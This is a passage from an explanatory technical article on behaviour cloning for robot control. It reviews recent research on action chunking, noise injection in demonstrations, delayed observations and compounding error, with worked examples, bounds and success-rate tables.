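That last result is an example of *action chunking*, in which the policy observes the state once, predicts a sequence of actions and executes them before observing the state again. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, prove that this removes the exponential growth if the system is stable in open loop and the chunks are long enough. The total squared deviation from the expert's trajectory is then at most a constant, independent of H, times the total squared action error on the recordings. The required chunk length grows only with the logarithm of the constants that describe stability and smoothness.

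Systems A and B show why chunk length matters. Suppose the learner is in A but copies the expert for B. If it observes the system at every step, p grows by a factor of 2.3 each time. In a chunk, only the first correction is wrong. The learner expects that correction to bring p to zero, so it plans no more corrections to p, and the system has time to settle. p still grows 3-fold per chunk with chunks of 5 and 1.8-fold with chunks of 10, but it shrinks to 0.89 of its previous size with chunks of 15 and to 0.38 with chunks of 20. With chunks of 15, p also shrinks if the learner has guessed A but is in B.

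The theorem assumes that the learner's chunks come from a policy that would be stable in some imagined system, as they do here. Ordinary training doesn't enforce this, and Zhang and colleagues list it as a limitation. The real system must also be stable in open loop. Many robot arms roughly satisfy this because a fast low-level controller tracks the positions the policy commands. HalfCheetah is not stable in open loop, and chunking made performance there much worse.

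Zhang and colleagues tested chunking on Tool Hang, a simulated assembly task, with a deterministic expert and a learner that observed the full state. Executing slightly longer chunks raised the success rate sharply. Training a network to predict many actions but executing only one before observing the state again helped much less.

### Adding noise to the demonstrations

For systems that are unstable without the expert, Zhang and colleagues change the data instead:

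1. Record half of the episodes normally.
2. In the other half, add random noise of size σ to each action as the robot executes it, but record the action that the expert intended.
3. Clone the expert on all the episodes together.

The noise in the expert's actions moves the robot slightly off course, and the expert's next intended action shows how to correct it. A learner's mistakes also enter through its actions, so the noise pushes the state in the same directions as those mistakes would. The data also vary most in the directions where the system amplifies disturbances most.

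Zhang and colleagues prove that the total squared deviation from the expert's trajectory is at most of order H/σ² times the total squared action error on the combined data. The bound requires the expert's closed loop to be stable, the dynamics and policies to be smooth, and the noise to stay below a limit that depends on that smoothness.

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality converts these bounds on trajectories into bounds on reward. If e is now the root-mean-square action error per step, the gap is at most of order He for chunking and H^(3/2)·e/σ for noise injection. With H = 100, e = 0.001 and σ = 0.5, these are 0.1 and 2, ignoring constants that could be large.

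The clean episodes are needed because, with curved dynamics or policies, noise shifts the average path as well as spreading it, so a learner trained only on noisy episodes may have no examples of the path it has to follow. Zhang and colleagues construct a case in which a learner can identify the expert exactly from one clean episode, but is likely to have a squared error of at least order σ⁴ if it has only noisy episodes. Recording the noisy action instead of the intended one is even worse. On HalfCheetah, training on the noisy actions failed badly at the largest noise level, while training on the intended actions worked well.

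On the same robot, noise injection performed about as well as DAgger, although the researchers collected all the data before training any policy. Noise injection is therefore useful when an expert is unavailable during training. But it cannot be applied to a dataset that already exists, and Zhang and colleagues warn that uniform noise may be unsuitable for highly dexterous robots.

### Chunks and delayed reactions

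Two papers from August 2026 re-examine why chunking works. In *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) argue that chunking helps because the policy acts on old observations, not because it observes less often. They compare chunking with a *delayed* policy, which chooses a new action at every step from the state k steps earlier.

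Their theory assumes deterministic dynamics in which a difference in the state or action never grows by itself, and learned policies and rewards that change gradually. They construct a policy that sees only the current state and has a gap of order 2^H·ε, where ε is its action error on the expert's states. They prove that the gap is at most of order (k+1)^(H/k)·ε with either chunks of length k or a delay of k.

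In the example behind the lower bound, the expert always moves straight ahead. The learner moves ahead too, but at each step it also moves sideways by ε plus its current distance from the expert's path. Its distance is therefore ε after one step, then 3ε, 7ε and 15ε, roughly doubling each time. When the learner acts in chunks of k steps, every step in a chunk uses the distance at the start of that chunk, so each chunk multiplies the error by about k + 1. The next table gives the distance after 20 steps, in multiples of ε.

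| k | Chunks of k actions | Observation k steps old |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,295 | 250 |
| 10 | 120 | 65 |
| 20 | 20 | 20 |

A learner that uses the current state at every step is 1,048,575ε away by then. The delayed learner does best at k = 5 and k = 10 because its observation is always k steps old, whereas a chunk begins with a fresh observation.

This lower bound is weaker than that of Simchowitz and colleagues because it shows only that one particular learner can fail, not that every simple learner must. The gap can exceed H because the reward in the example falls without limit. The upper bound requires the learner to predict every action in a chunk to within ε, which becomes harder for long chunks if anything unexpected happens. Unlike the theorem of Zhang and colleagues, the upper bound still allows exponential growth for a fixed k, because the system here never damps an error by itself.

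Lazzati and colleagues then trained diffusion policies on human demonstrations from two sets of simulated robot tasks, Libero and Robomimic. They trained each network to predict 20 actions and varied only how they used the predictions. The table gives success rates in per cent. In the last column, the policy picks a delay at random at every step.

| Tasks | Current observation | Chunks | Fixed delay | Random delays |
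|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libero-90 | 68.9 | 89.2 | 94.0 | 93.6 |
| Libero-10 | 19.8 | 88.7 | 86.8 | 88.5 |
| Robomimic Can | 83.7 | 97.2 | 93.5 | 96.7 |
| Robomimic Square | 69.0 | 85.4 | 80.8 | 82.4 |
| Robomimic Transport | 3.3 | 12.6 | 7.9 | 12.1 |
| Robomimic Tool Hang | 28.0 | 75.2 | 51.6 | 71.8 |

A fixed delay helped as much as chunking on Libero but not on Robomimic. On every task, including three with a real robot arm, random delays came close to chunking or beat it. Lazzati and colleagues infer that chunking also works like an ensemble, a group of predictors whose errors partly cancel, because it uses predictions made from observations of different ages. Combining five separately trained networks raised success on Transport to 41.5%. These results are for robots that act 15 to 20 times a second, and delayed policies no longer matched chunking at 50 to 60 times a second.

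### Is compounding error the reason?

Pauses in human demonstrations may also explain why action chunking helps. A person opening a drawer may pause at the handle to check the grip. A policy that sees only the current image can't tell how long it has been waiting, so it may wait too long or never pull. Executing the pause and the pull as a single chunk avoids this problem, so chunking can help even when errors do not compound.

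*Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tested the two explanations against each other. Its diffusion policies predicted 15 actions from the last two images, and the experiments varied how many of these the robot executed before the policy predicted again from new images. With human demonstrations, an intermediate number worked best on all four simulated tasks. Executing one action at a time was best or nearly so when the demonstrations came from programs that used only information available to the policy. On a furniture-assembly task, adding hidden plans, pauses and repeated alignment movements to the program made an intermediate number best again.

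They then tried to reduce compounding error directly on the furniture task. If compounding error were the main reason for chunking, the best number of actions per chunk should have dropped towards one.

- **More data.** With 100 demonstrations from the program without hidden behaviour, executing four actions at a time was best. Going from 200 to 1,000 demonstrations shifted the preference only slightly towards shorter execution.
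- **Corrections.** Three rounds of HG-DAgger, with 40 corrections each, caused a slight shift for that program and no noticeable one when the program paused and repeated itself.

Giving the policy a longer memory had a larger effect. With 200 human demonstrations, the best number of actions to execute at a time fell from six to one or two as the memory grew from two images to 16 or 20. With 1,000 demonstrations from the program with hidden behaviour, the best long-memory policies executed fewer than four actions at a time and had a success rate of 93.2%, while the best short-memory policy executed six and had a success rate of 90.6%. The longer memory therefore mainly removed the need for chunking and added only a little to the success rate.

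Lazzati and colleagues give less weight to the demonstrator's hidden behaviour. For each Libero task, they measured how much better an old observation predicted the human's action than the current one did, and found that this difference had little correlation with how much chunking helped. But that measure is indirect, whereas Zeng and colleagues changed the demonstrator and kept the rest of the training fixed.

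The amount of data may explain part of the disagreement. Lazzati and colleagues had only 50 demonstrations per Libero task, and the advantage of chunking over using the current observation fell from 39 percentage points with 10 demonstrations to 20 points with all 50. Zeng and colleagues mostly used 200 or more demonstrations, but with 100 they too found a benefit from chunking that looked like an effect of compounding error. Both patterns fit a bound in which a growth factor multiplies ε, since more data shrinks ε. But the main experiments in both papers compare success rates on tasks of fixed length, so they do not show whether errors on these robots grow exponentially with the horizon.

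The Tool Hang result of Zhang and colleagues remains the main evidence against the memory explanation, because chunking helped even though their expert used only the current state. Zeng and colleagues suggest that 100 or fewer demonstrations may have been too few. They also point out that the expert succeeded only about 70% of the time, and that discarding its failures could have made the remaining demonstrations depend on more than the current state. They did not rerun the experiment to test either suggestion.
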